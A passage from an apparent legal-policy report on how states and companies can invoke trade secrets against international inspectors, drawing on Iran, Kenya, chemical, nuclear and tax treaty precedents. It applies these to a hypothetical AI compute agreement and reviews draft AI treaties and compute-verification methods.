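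By then Iran was relying less on the statute. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It said normal inspections would be inconsistent with its essential security considerations, and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Iran did not explain in the letter which law made safeguards untenable. Most of the letter was a different plea, that Iran could not safely perform its obligations. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the elimination of perceived threats.

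Iran had serious grounds for complaint. The agency's General Conference had resolved decades earlier that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and international law, and Grossi repeated this on the day of the first strikes. Two nuclear-armed states carried out the attacks, and Israel targeted Iranian scientists. Iran also accused Grossi of refusing to condemn the attacks and of helping to bring them about through his reports.

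The warning in the February letter soon proved correct. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks that Grossi had attended, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. According to the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" but insisted that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement.

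The attacks explain much of Iran's refusal, but probably not all of it. The safeguards agreement also requires written reports on the damaged facilities and their nuclear material. Iran could write these without taking inspectors to the bombed sites, but it has not supplied even a partial one. The agency also offered to examine the design of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in an office in Tehran instead of at the site, but it still does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran can reply that such information could help an enemy choose targets. In November 2026 it complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances of confidentiality. The rules on force majeure and necessity determine whether this kind of danger can excuse a breach.

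### The report to the Security Council

Press accounts differ on when the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the date affects what the case proves. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. The agency's documents date it to 12 June 2025, a day before the first attack and almost three weeks before the suspension law took effect.

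On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (text in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The Board recalled the 2025 finding and made no new one, but it regretted that Iran had failed to remedy its non-compliance and counted the missing information and access as part of that failure. It also stressed that the safeguards agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended", the Board's clearest rejection of the theory behind Iran's law.

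On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors said that the agency's statute had required the report since the 2025 finding, and that the Board had delayed it several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. The formal ground was the older dispute over undeclared sites, with the loss of access as an additional concern, so Iran was not reported simply for passing a law.

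No court has ruled on the suspension law either. The agency, as the other party to the agreement, rejected the law, and most governments on a political body supported the agency. Their response carries some weight as practice, but less than a court judgment would. Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis.

Iran's reply in September barely mentioned domestic law. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that granting safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei denied that Iran had ever been in non-compliance and blamed the attacks for the circumstances that others called violations. The sponsors responded in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that, according to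 the agency, no current technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out. Two weeks later, Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. That offer is hard to reconcile with a claim of impossibility, unless Iran meant that a deal would end the threat of further strikes.

The vote has not reopened the sites. It imposed no sanctions, and Russia and China can veto any in the Security Council. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi told the council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation". Inspectors did enter the Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). But Iran told the agency in November that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the American president was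 threatening further attacks. It promised to resume full implementation once "the relevant legal and actual conditions" allowed.

When the Board met again on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Seventeen months after the first strikes, no inspector had entered a bombed facility. The agency could not say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was, or how much remained of the 440.9 kilograms it had estimated before the attacks.

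### Kenya and the president's bank records

Kenya's dispute is closer to State A's in one important respect, because the information belonged to a private person and private companies held some of it. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity, was prosecuting Uhuru Kenyatta over the violence that followed Kenya's December 2007 election. Kenyatta denied the charges, and he became president in 2013 while the case was pending.

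In April 2012 the prosecutor asked Kenya's government for financial and other records that might show whether Kenyatta had funded the violence. After two years of argument, a revised request in April 2014 listed eight categories of records, including company holdings, land, tax, bank accounts and telephone records. Government offices held the tax and land files, but Kenya would have had to get the bank and telephone records from private firms.

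Kenya's attorney general, Githu Muigai, argued that under Kenyan law the government needed either Kenyatta's consent or a court order to hand over his private records. Kenya's constitution does protect privacy, and many countries would require a court order before releasing anyone's bank statements. But the argument was awkward because Kenyatta headed the government that said it might need his consent.

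Kenya's argument had more support in the treaty than Iran's did. Under Article 93 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, parties must comply with requests for assistance "under procedures of national law". Article 99 likewise requires a state to execute requests by the relevant procedure under its own law. Kenya could therefore say it was applying the treaty, much as France did when it refused to give Djibouti the criminal file.

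But other provisions limit how far a state can use its procedures as an excuse. Article 88 requires every party to have procedures under national law for all the forms of cooperation the treaty lists, which under Article 93 include providing records. National law can determine who signs the order and which court hears the application, but a state cannot refuse to provide records because it has no procedure for obtaining them. If Kenyan law required a court order, the government had to apply for one.

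The treaty also covers real conflicts with domestic law. If an existing fundamental legal principle of general application prohibits a measure the court has requested, the state must promptly consult the court. If consultation does not resolve the problem, the court must modify its request. A privacy rule that a judge can lift on application would be unlikely to qualify as such a prohibition.

These provisions make Kenya's case an imperfect test of Article 27, because the Rome Statute gives national law a role that State A's access clause does not. If an AI agreement provided for inspections "under procedures of national law" but had no equivalent of Article 88, State A would have a better argument than Kenya had.

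On 3 December 2014, the trial judges found that Kenya had fallen short of the good-faith cooperation the treaty required, but they declined to refer the country to the Assembly of States Parties, where the court's member governments meet. Two days later, the prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta for lack of evidence.

The prosecutor appealed against the decision not to refer Kenya, and in August 2015 the appeals judges set it aside and sent the question back. They held that the trial judges had conflated whether Kenya had met its treaty obligations with whether the criminal case against Kenyatta was fair. A state's duty to produce records does not depend on how strong the prosecution's case is. An AI inspectorate could use the same reasoning against a state that said the company's code would probably have shown nothing.

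On 19 September 2016 the trial judges found that Kenya had failed to comply and referred it to the Assembly. They faulted the government for not giving clear and timely answers and for taking no meaningful steps to compel production of the records. In practice, that criticism defeats the consent argument, because a government that says it needs a court order has to show that it tried to get one.

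The referral came too late to help the prosecution, because the court had formally ended the case against Kenyatta in March 2015. The Rome Statute lets the Assembly consider a state's failure to cooperate, but it specifies no penalty and gives the Assembly no way to seize bank records in Nairobi.

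## When does a treaty itself let a state protect company secrets?

Kenya's argument was stronger than Iran's because the Rome Statute itself refers to national law. Some inspection treaties go further and include a clause on trade secrets, private property or searches. A state that relies on such a clause is applying the treaty, so Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not bar its argument. The dispute is then over how much the clause protects and what the state must do in return.

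The same facts can support an argument from internal law or one from the treaty. Suppose Company F's training code is a trade secret under a statute in State A. If A tells the inspectorate that the statute forbids disclosure, it is invoking internal law, and the inspectorate can reject the argument without reading the statute. But if the AI agreement lets a party withhold proprietary information that has no bearing on compliance, A can argue that the code falls under that clause. The statute is then only evidence that the code is secret, and the inspectorate has to address what the treaty means.

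A treaty clause that merely mentions company secrets may not entitle a state to refuse inspectors. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". This obliges inspectors to keep what they learn confidential. Because that duty presupposes that they will learn something, a state cannot turn it into a right to keep them out.

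### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, probably has the most detailed rules on protecting company secrets, because its inspectors may need to enter private chemical plants. Any party that suspects another of violating the convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the other party's territory. The inspected state can't veto the inspection. Only the Executive Council, a body of member governments, can stop it, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

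Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state both a right and a duty to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. The state must provide access so that inspectors can establish the relevant facts, but it may protect confidential information unrelated to the convention.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, sets out the detailed procedure. Under paragraph 38, the state must provide access within the perimeter that the requesting state has drawn around the site, but it negotiates with the inspectors over which places they see and how, a process called managed access. Under paragraph 39, the state must provide this access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. That includes 36 hours to bring them to the site, then up to 72 hours for the two sides to settle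 any disagreement about the perimeter. The state must generally open sites it has already declared to the inspectorate much sooner.

A company could use those four and a half days to remove evidence. To discourage this, the state has 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The US government's commentary on the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, notes that this duty matters especially at private plants, which the state might not control.

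Paragraph 41 requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" it has concerning proprietary rights or searches and seizures. In its commentary, the US government calls this a "constitutional qualifier" and argues that the United States would not violate the convention if the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, required it to limit the inspectors' access. Because of paragraph 41, the constitution helps to determine how much access the United States owes. The same argument would otherwise fail under the customary rule that Article 27 codifies.

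However, the only internal law that a state can rely on under the paragraph is a constitutional obligation concerning property or searches. An ordinary trade-secrets statute, a ministry's regulation or a confidentiality contract does not qualify. The state must still give the greatest degree of access that its constitution permits, so if the constitution requires a warrant, the government must apply for one. The US statute that implements the convention provides for such warrants.

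In many countries the qualifier would make little difference. Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues (1993) surveyed legal scholars on the law of 18 states for *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Only a few of those states would let a court stop an inspection because it might reveal a trade secret. More commonly, the owner could claim damages if the secret got out. A government that has to pay compensation afterwards can still admit inspectors, so it has no constitutional obligation that would reduce the access it owes.

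Paragraph 41 ends by prohibiting a state from using the paragraph to hide activities that the convention bans. This is sensible but hard to enforce directly, because inspectors outside a locked building cannot know whether the state is hiding a nerve agent or a patentable process. According to the US commentary, a state needs a legitimate reason for invoking the paragraph but does not have to disclose that reason.

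In practice, the main limit on a state that withholds access is therefore its duty to offer a substitute. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide "alternative means" of clarifying the suspicion. The US commentary describes this duty as a counterweight to paragraph 41. A state that withholds more on constitutional grounds has to supply more in some other form.

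Paragraph 48 lists ways to protect secrets during the visit. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off instrument displays. It may have inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to a particular area. It may also restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that inspectors can learn whether a reactor has held sarin without learning the recipe for the company's pesticide.

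Under paragraphs 49 and 50, the state must then make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unconnected with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, consider the state's proposals for protecting secrets, and avoid collecting information that is clearly irrelevant.

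If the state still refuses to lift a cover, the inspectors cannot remove it themselves. But their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and the Executive Council then considers whether the state has violated the convention. No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the council would treat a government that kept inspectors out of a building on constitutional grounds. The US commentary assumes that a state can deny access to individual buildings. Refusing access to an entire site would be much harder to reconcile with the words "greatest degree of access".

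### Managed access to nuclear sites

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gives inspectors broader access than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. At the end of 2025 it was in force for 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but sometimes give only two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

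Under Article 7 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, a state can request managed access to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". The agency must then agree arrangements with the state, but these may not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The state can therefore influence how an inspection proceeds, but it cannot use commercial secrets to block the checks needed for that assurance.

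This wording is stricter than the chemical treaty's in two ways. Article 7 has no constitutional qualifier, so a state cannot invoke it on the ground that its constitution protects factory owners from searches. Managed access under Article 7 must also allow the agency to reach a credible conclusion, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state can meet its duty to offer alternatives by making every reasonable effort, even if the inspectors remain unconvinced.

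Under Article 5 of the protocol, a state that is "unable" to provide access to certain locations away from its nuclear sites must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. For places on a nuclear site, the protocol requires access and doesn't offer this alternative. An AI agreement could make a similar distinction, with unconditional access to the largest data centres and more flexible rules for offices where engineers write code.

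### Trade secrets and bank secrecy in tax treaties

Tax authorities have long faced the same conflict, because the records one government wants are often held by a bank or business in another country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a Model Tax Convention that governments use as a template for bilateral treaties. Its Article 26 requires each party to supply information that is foreseeably relevant to the other's taxes.

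Its third paragraph lets a state withhold information that would disclose a trade, business or industrial secret, even if the information is relevant to the tax inquiry. Neither the chemical nor the nuclear rules would allow this in an inspection. The state also does not have to take measures that conflict with its own laws and administrative practice, or supply information that it could not obtain under those laws. Those laws include ordinary statutes as well as constitutions, so a state can rely on much more of its internal law here than under paragraph 41.

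The OECD's commentary interprets the exception narrowly, warning that too broad a reading of "secret" would make the exchange of information ineffective. It explains that financial records are not normally trade secrets. If a purchase ledger reveals a product's formula, the state should remove the formula and send the rest.

In 2005 the OECD added a fifth paragraph to deal with bank secrecy, which says a state may not decline a request "solely because" a bank, another financial institution, a nominee or a trustee holds the information. Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland, which all had strong bank-secrecy rules, entered reservations but withdrew them in 2009 under international pressure. The exception still protects real trade secrets that a bank holds, such as a secret process that a customer described in a loan application.

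Treaty drafters can keep a general exception while ruling out one excuse by name, as they did with the bank-secrecy rule. An AI agreement could similarly say that a party may not refuse to provide computing records solely because a cloud provider holds them for a customer. Without such a clause, F could object that its contracts promise confidentiality, and A could try to present that promise as a business secret.

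### The failed protocol on biological weapons

In 2001 a dispute over commercial secrets helped to block an inspection treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. From 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations from certain laboratories and factories, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The drafts included managed access and an article on confidentiality, which would have required the new organisation to request only the information it needed and to work in the least intrusive way.

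American drug companies were not reassured, because a company's most valuable secret may be a particular strain of microbe, and a visitor who left with a few living cells could grow more. Testing only for listed substances, as chemical inspectors do, works less well when the suspicious item and the valuable item are both organisms in a fermenter, and when the same equipment can make either a vaccine or a weapon.

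In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the chairman's compromise text, and the negotiations collapsed that summer. He said the text would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to verify compliance. Addressing one objection would have made the other worse, because stronger protection for companies would have made the visits less informative, and more intrusive visits would have increased the companies' exposure. European governments with large drug industries were willing to continue working from the text, so the commercial risk was probably not prohibitive in itself.

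The United States broke no law by refusing to join the protocol, because it had not accepted any inspection duty under it. Its companies' secrets were a reason not to join. Chile's delegate had made a similar argument in Vienna, that a state may cite its constitution before it signs a treaty. A, by contrast, raised F's secrets after joining the agreement.

### What Brazil hid at Resende

The best-known inspection dispute over a trade secret took place in Brazil in 2004 and ended in a settlement. Brazil was about to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Enrichment plants use fast-spinning centrifuges to increase the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched far enough, be used in bombs.

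In April, Brazil did not let visiting IAEA inspectors view many of the centrifuge components, Arms Control Today reported. Brazil offered tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant and on the surrounding area. According to Arms Control Today, it said that its machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it. The secret was apparently in the bearings. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, reports that the Brazilian centrifuge used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil feared two hours' notice would not give it time to cover them.

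The agency wanted to be sure that nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme. Measuring what enters and leaves a plant helps, but it depends on knowing every entry and exit point. The pipes and valves matter because they could reveal a hidden outlet. They also show how the centrifuges connect, which affects how highly the plant can enrich uranium. An inspector would learn much less about diversion from the bearings.

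The settlement followed this difference. On 19 October Brazil let inspectors see pipes and valves while panels hid other components. Inspectors returned in mid-November to check the plant's design. On 25 November the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Under the compromise Squassoni and Fite describe, Brazil could hide the bearings in the first of four planned modules but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for later ones. The agency would add surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the rows of centrifuges.

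Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so it could not rely on Article 7. But the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which Brazil's own broadly resembles, already contained a similar provision. At a state's request, the agency can draw a separate accounting boundary around a "process step involving commercially sensitive information" and measure the material that crosses it, so inspectors can account for the uranium without studying the equipment inside.

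Some observers doubted that Brazil's motive was purely commercial, and there were rumours that the panels hid a design Brazil had obtained covertly from Germany or Pakistan. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Milhollin and Palmer, 2004) warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. The rumours do not necessarily undermine the settlement, because where a centrifuge came from is a separate question from whether anyone is diverting uranium from it. But they show why an inspectorate should ask for evidence that would be convincing even if the state's stated reason were false.

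The agency later said it had the access it needed, according to an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian. Inspections have continued since. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), from the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, describes unannounced and short-notice inspections conducted with the IAEA and reports 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries.

Resende differs from the worked case in two ways. A state-owned company ran the plant with centrifuges the navy had designed, so the government could change its position without overcoming a private owner's objections. Brazil also wanted to start the plant and needed the agency to approve the inspection arrangements first. An inspectorate would have less leverage over a data centre that was already running.

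### A test for Company F's training code

The chemical and nuclear rules and the Resende settlement suggest a general test for secrecy claims. A state has a good argument that it has not breached its access duty if the treaty has a clause that covers the claim, the secret is unrelated to the question the inspectors are trying to answer, and the state has offered a substitute that could answer that question. No treaty states the test in quite this form, and the OECD's trade-secret exception is more lenient, so the treaty's actual wording always comes first.

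State A's AI agreement requires access to large data centres and has no clause on secrets, which weakens A's case from the start. Several well-known inspection treaties do have such a clause, so an inspectorate could argue that the omission was deliberate. A might reply that the inspectorate must use its rights in good faith, and that demanding information unrelated to compliance would go beyond the purpose of the inspection. That is a reasonable argument for keeping irrelevant files closed, but it does not justify keeping the inspectors out of the building.

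Adding a clause would help A only if its wording fitted the facts. If the agreement copied paragraph 41 of the chemical rules, the injunction would have to rest on A's constitution, but F obtained it on trade secrecy grounds. A would need to show that its constitution protected the code as property and prohibited disclosure to inspectors, rather than just entitling F to compensation. If the agreement copied Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, A could insist on managed access for F's code but could not refuse the visit.

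Whether the code is unrelated to compliance depends on what the AI agreement limits. If the agreement capped any single training run at 10^26 operations, a data centre that performed 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days would have exceeded the cap by putting more than about 29 per cent of that computing into one run. Inspectors could investigate this by counting chips and comparing electricity use with the records of each job. F's methods for making training more efficient would be largely irrelevant, like the bearings at Resende. Some of the code might still matter, such as the settings that determine how long a run lasts or how F divides it between sites.

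If the agreement instead prohibited models with certain dangerous capabilities, the code and model weights could be the main evidence. A clause that protected only unrelated secrets would then not cover them. This is closer to the drug companies' problem in 2001, when the valuable organism could also be what an inspector needed to examine. A could still negotiate how the inspectors studied the model, but it could not use the clause to withhold the model.

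There are several plausible substitutes for handing over the code. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) discusses logs of how a data centre has used its computers, and chips that could confirm cryptographically how they have been used without disclosing the training process. At a state's request, the IAEA will examine particularly sensitive nuclear design information on the state's premises, so that the documents never leave. F could similarly let two inspectors read the disputed files on one of its own computers, with no network connection and no copying. Or inspectors could run an agreed program that reports only whether a training run exceeded the cap, much as a chemical instrument can report only whether sarin is present.

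These methods will not always remove the conflict. Daley warns that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting the exposure leaves some uncertainty. Logs are also less convincing if F can edit them before the inspectors arrive.

A's letter would fail even under a generous secrecy clause, because it offers nothing in place of the visit. The injunction is also much broader than the secret, since it keeps inspectors away from the chips and the electricity meters as well as the training code that F objected to exposing. A would have had a far better case if, within the 72 hours, it had persuaded the court to narrow the injunction, brought the inspectors into the computer halls with the screens turned off, and proposed a way to check the job records.

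Even after A had done all this, the inspectors might still be unsure whether F had exceeded the cap. If the agreement were worded like the chemical treaty, A might have met its duty by making every reasonable effort, even though the doubt remained. With wording like Article 7, the inspectorate could insist on any further activity it needed for credible assurance, including a supervised look at the code.

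## What do the proposed AI agreements say about company secrets?

Researchers, not governments, have written the most detailed inspection clauses for AI so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, has drafted a complete treaty. It would require states to give inspectors access, and commercial secrets would mainly limit what inspectors may pass on. Most other proposals explain how inspections might work but don't settle the legal wording, so a state that adopted them could still dispute what it had promised.

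### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also create an inspectorate, the International Superintelligence Agency, to monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the agency would monitor many firms that have secrets to protect but have never trained a frontier model. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and expect governments to rework the text.

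Article X contains the clearest duty to give access. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If a majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council approves, access "must be granted by the nation" where the site is located within 24 hours. This is an obligation of result, and it falls on that state regardless of who owns the site, so State A would have to grant access even if a foreign parent owned Company F.

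The 24-hour wait is much shorter than the chemical treaty's 108 hours, but a data centre with 100,000 chips, working at the rate assumed earlier, would reach the draft's cap in about seven hours. During the wait, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard for F to remove chips, but it would not stop F from deleting files.

Nothing in Article X lets a party withhold something because it is a company secret. One division of the agency must "take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets", which limits what the agency does with information it already has. Inspectors on a challenge inspection must protect "the sensitive information of the inspected state" and tell the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the treaty. Read literally, the inspectors' duty does not cover F's code, which belongs to F, not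 the state. F's lawyers would want the clause to name private information. They would also worry about the word "pertinent", because it could allow inspectors to disclose part of the code to a council that includes the governments of F's foreign competitors.

Company F has no right to object under the draft, but state A has some control over who the inspectors are, because both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve them. If A rejected every name, it would be using a power the treaty gives it, which is a better position than citing an injunction. However, a party that approved nobody would have trouble showing good faith. The agency is also supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most of these disputes.

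Other articles require access to the material F most wants to protect. Before any training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the party must send the agency a report that includes "all training code". It must also give agency staff supervised access to the data and, on request, hand over checkpoints (saved copies of the model, including its weights). At declared clusters, parties accept continuous verification. One of the listed methods is to rerun a company's workloads at the agency's facility, which would take F's code off its premises.

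The draft also penalizes secrecy, even if no one proves a breach. If a party gives the agency's staff too little access to the data, the agency may refuse to allow the run. If the agency cannot get enough assurance about how a cluster is being used, the party must power the chips off. F could keep its secrets, but it would have to stop training. This may be the draft's most useful idea, because a secrecy claim would no longer keep a disputed project going. However, it assumes that A's government can switch off machines in a building it may be unable to enter.

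The draft also lets the agency adjust its methods to a cluster's sensitivity for national security. It does not mention commercial sensitivity, and A could not easily argue that the provision covers it. When the agency tests a model, other parties get no access to it unless "the model owner" agrees, so F can refuse access to rival governments but not to the agency.

Article IX concerns research more than hardware. The agency may interview researchers and place auditors inside "selected high-risk organizations". Here the parties promise only to "assist in the implementation" of these measures, which looks more like an obligation of conduct. If F turned an auditor away, A could argue that it had assisted by fining F and ordering it to cooperate. Each party must also pass any laws it needs to penalise restricted research, but the article does not require parties to penalise a company that refuses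 auditors, which is the law A would need.

Article X is the only clause that expressly overrides private rights. It makes non-disclosure agreements "void and unenforceable" against employees and others who report violations. F might argue that its other confidentiality contracts are therefore still enforceable. A judge in A might find that persuasive, but the inspectorate could answer that the access duty has no exception for contracts. Article X also reduces what F gains by keeping inspectors out, since an engineer could lawfully describe what is inside.

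None of the draft's 15 articles deals with reservations, so a government could try to join subject to its own trade-secret laws. Other parties would then have to argue that such a reservation defeated the treaty's purpose.

A version published in November 2025 gives governments an easier way to shield their companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either government could stop an inspection of its own companies by voting against it, without citing trade secrets or breaching the access duty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they think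 the alternative is far worse.

### Proposals that leave the wording open

In November 2026 the online journal Just Security published a two-part case for an agreement between the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit. An audit requirement does not by itself establish who must provide access. A company that agrees by contract to admit an auditor and later refuses has broken the contract, but state A has to answer for the refusal only if it has promised other states that the audit will take place.

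A week later, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum. The paper examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It is research, not treaty language, but the idea of a checkable claim has legal value. If the only question under an AI agreement were whether any training run at a site exceeded 10^26 operations, the parties could say fairly precisely which of F's secrets were unrelated to compliance. A vaguer promise to develop AI safely would make almost everything F owns potentially relevant.

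F would prefer the approach in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing inspections "so they do not undermine trade secrets". This is sensible policy advice, but if drafters copied the phrase into a treaty, A could object to any inspection that touched F's code by claiming that the inspection was badly designed. At the other extreme, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections", in which countries' human auditors would monitor the research inside each other's frontier companies. The auditors could build on the companies' own monitoring systems, such as recordings of employees' screens. Auditors with that much access would see nearly all of a company's secrets.

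Much of the technical literature sets the problem aside. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to track chips and enforce limits on their use, but expressly excludes "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions".

The Council of Europe's convention puts its obligations on the states that ratify it, as GPPi notes, but it leaves oversight to their national bodies and does not require them to give outside inspectors access. If F refused to open its records to one of A's oversight bodies, the dispute would start under A's own law. Another party to the convention could complain that A's oversight was ineffective, but it could not demand to see the records itself.

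### When a computation can answer the inspectors' question

Secrecy claims usually rest on the assumption that inspectors cannot check F's compliance without learning how F works. Cryptography may weaken that assumption. Lawfare describes a method in which one side runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other side only the result, with proof that it ran the right program on the right data.

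*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work in a data centre. Devices called network taps record the traffic between machines. The operator commits to the records in advance, for instance by giving the inspectorate a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The inspectorate then picks records at random, and a computer with no outside connection checks them and releases only the outcome. The design could instead use zero-knowledge proofs if they mature. These establish a fact mathematically without revealing the data behind it.

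Inspectors could sample records at random instead of checking them all. If F had falsified 1 per cent of its records and the inspectors tested 500 of them, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. This calculation assumes that the test always detects a false record, and it does not cover machines that have no tap.

Suppose the inspectorate asks whether any training run exceeded the cap, and F objects to exposing its code. The inspectorate offers to run the check on the isolated computer, so that only a yes or a no leaves the building. If A refuses both the visit and the check, trade secrecy no longer explains the refusal, because the check would not have revealed the code. Under a managed-access clause, A would have failed to offer or accept a substitute. Under the agreement A actually signed, which has no clause on secrets, A was in breach as soon as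 the 72 hours expired. The offer would still matter, because it would answer A's best remaining argument, that the inspectors were demanding more than they needed.

A might also use the technology to argue that inspectors have no reason to enter at all if a computation can settle the question. The inspectorate can answer that a computation covers only the machines connected to it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, inspectors would work in person to count chips, examine them for tampering and audit security. None of these tasks requires F's code, so F's secrecy claim gives A no reason to keep inspectors out of the computer halls.

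A state may also have good reason to reject a particular device. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust in decades of arms-control talks, because each feared the other's spies would hide something in it. A state that turned down a foreign-made monitor for this reason would not necessarily be hiding a violation. Its position would be much stronger if it proposed another device or offered to build one jointly.

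### How far the methods have come

Physical checks are the closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible in under a year, and jointly monitoring a data centre's perimeter and gates as highly feasible in under two years.

Proving what the chips computed is harder. The main commercial technique is confidential computing. A sealed part of a processor runs a program, hidden even from the machine's owner, and then signs a statement of what it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model this way and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions are approved. The paper concludes that the technique is becoming practical for running a finished model (inference).

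According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a future product generation will bring broader support. For now, an inspectorate could plausibly use the method to confirm which model F is running on a single chip, but not to certify a whole frontier training run.

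Other designs avoid relying on the chip's maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster. This addresses the fear of hidden spying tools, but someone still has to analyse the evidence to find out whether F complied. Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is still building such tools and needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most.

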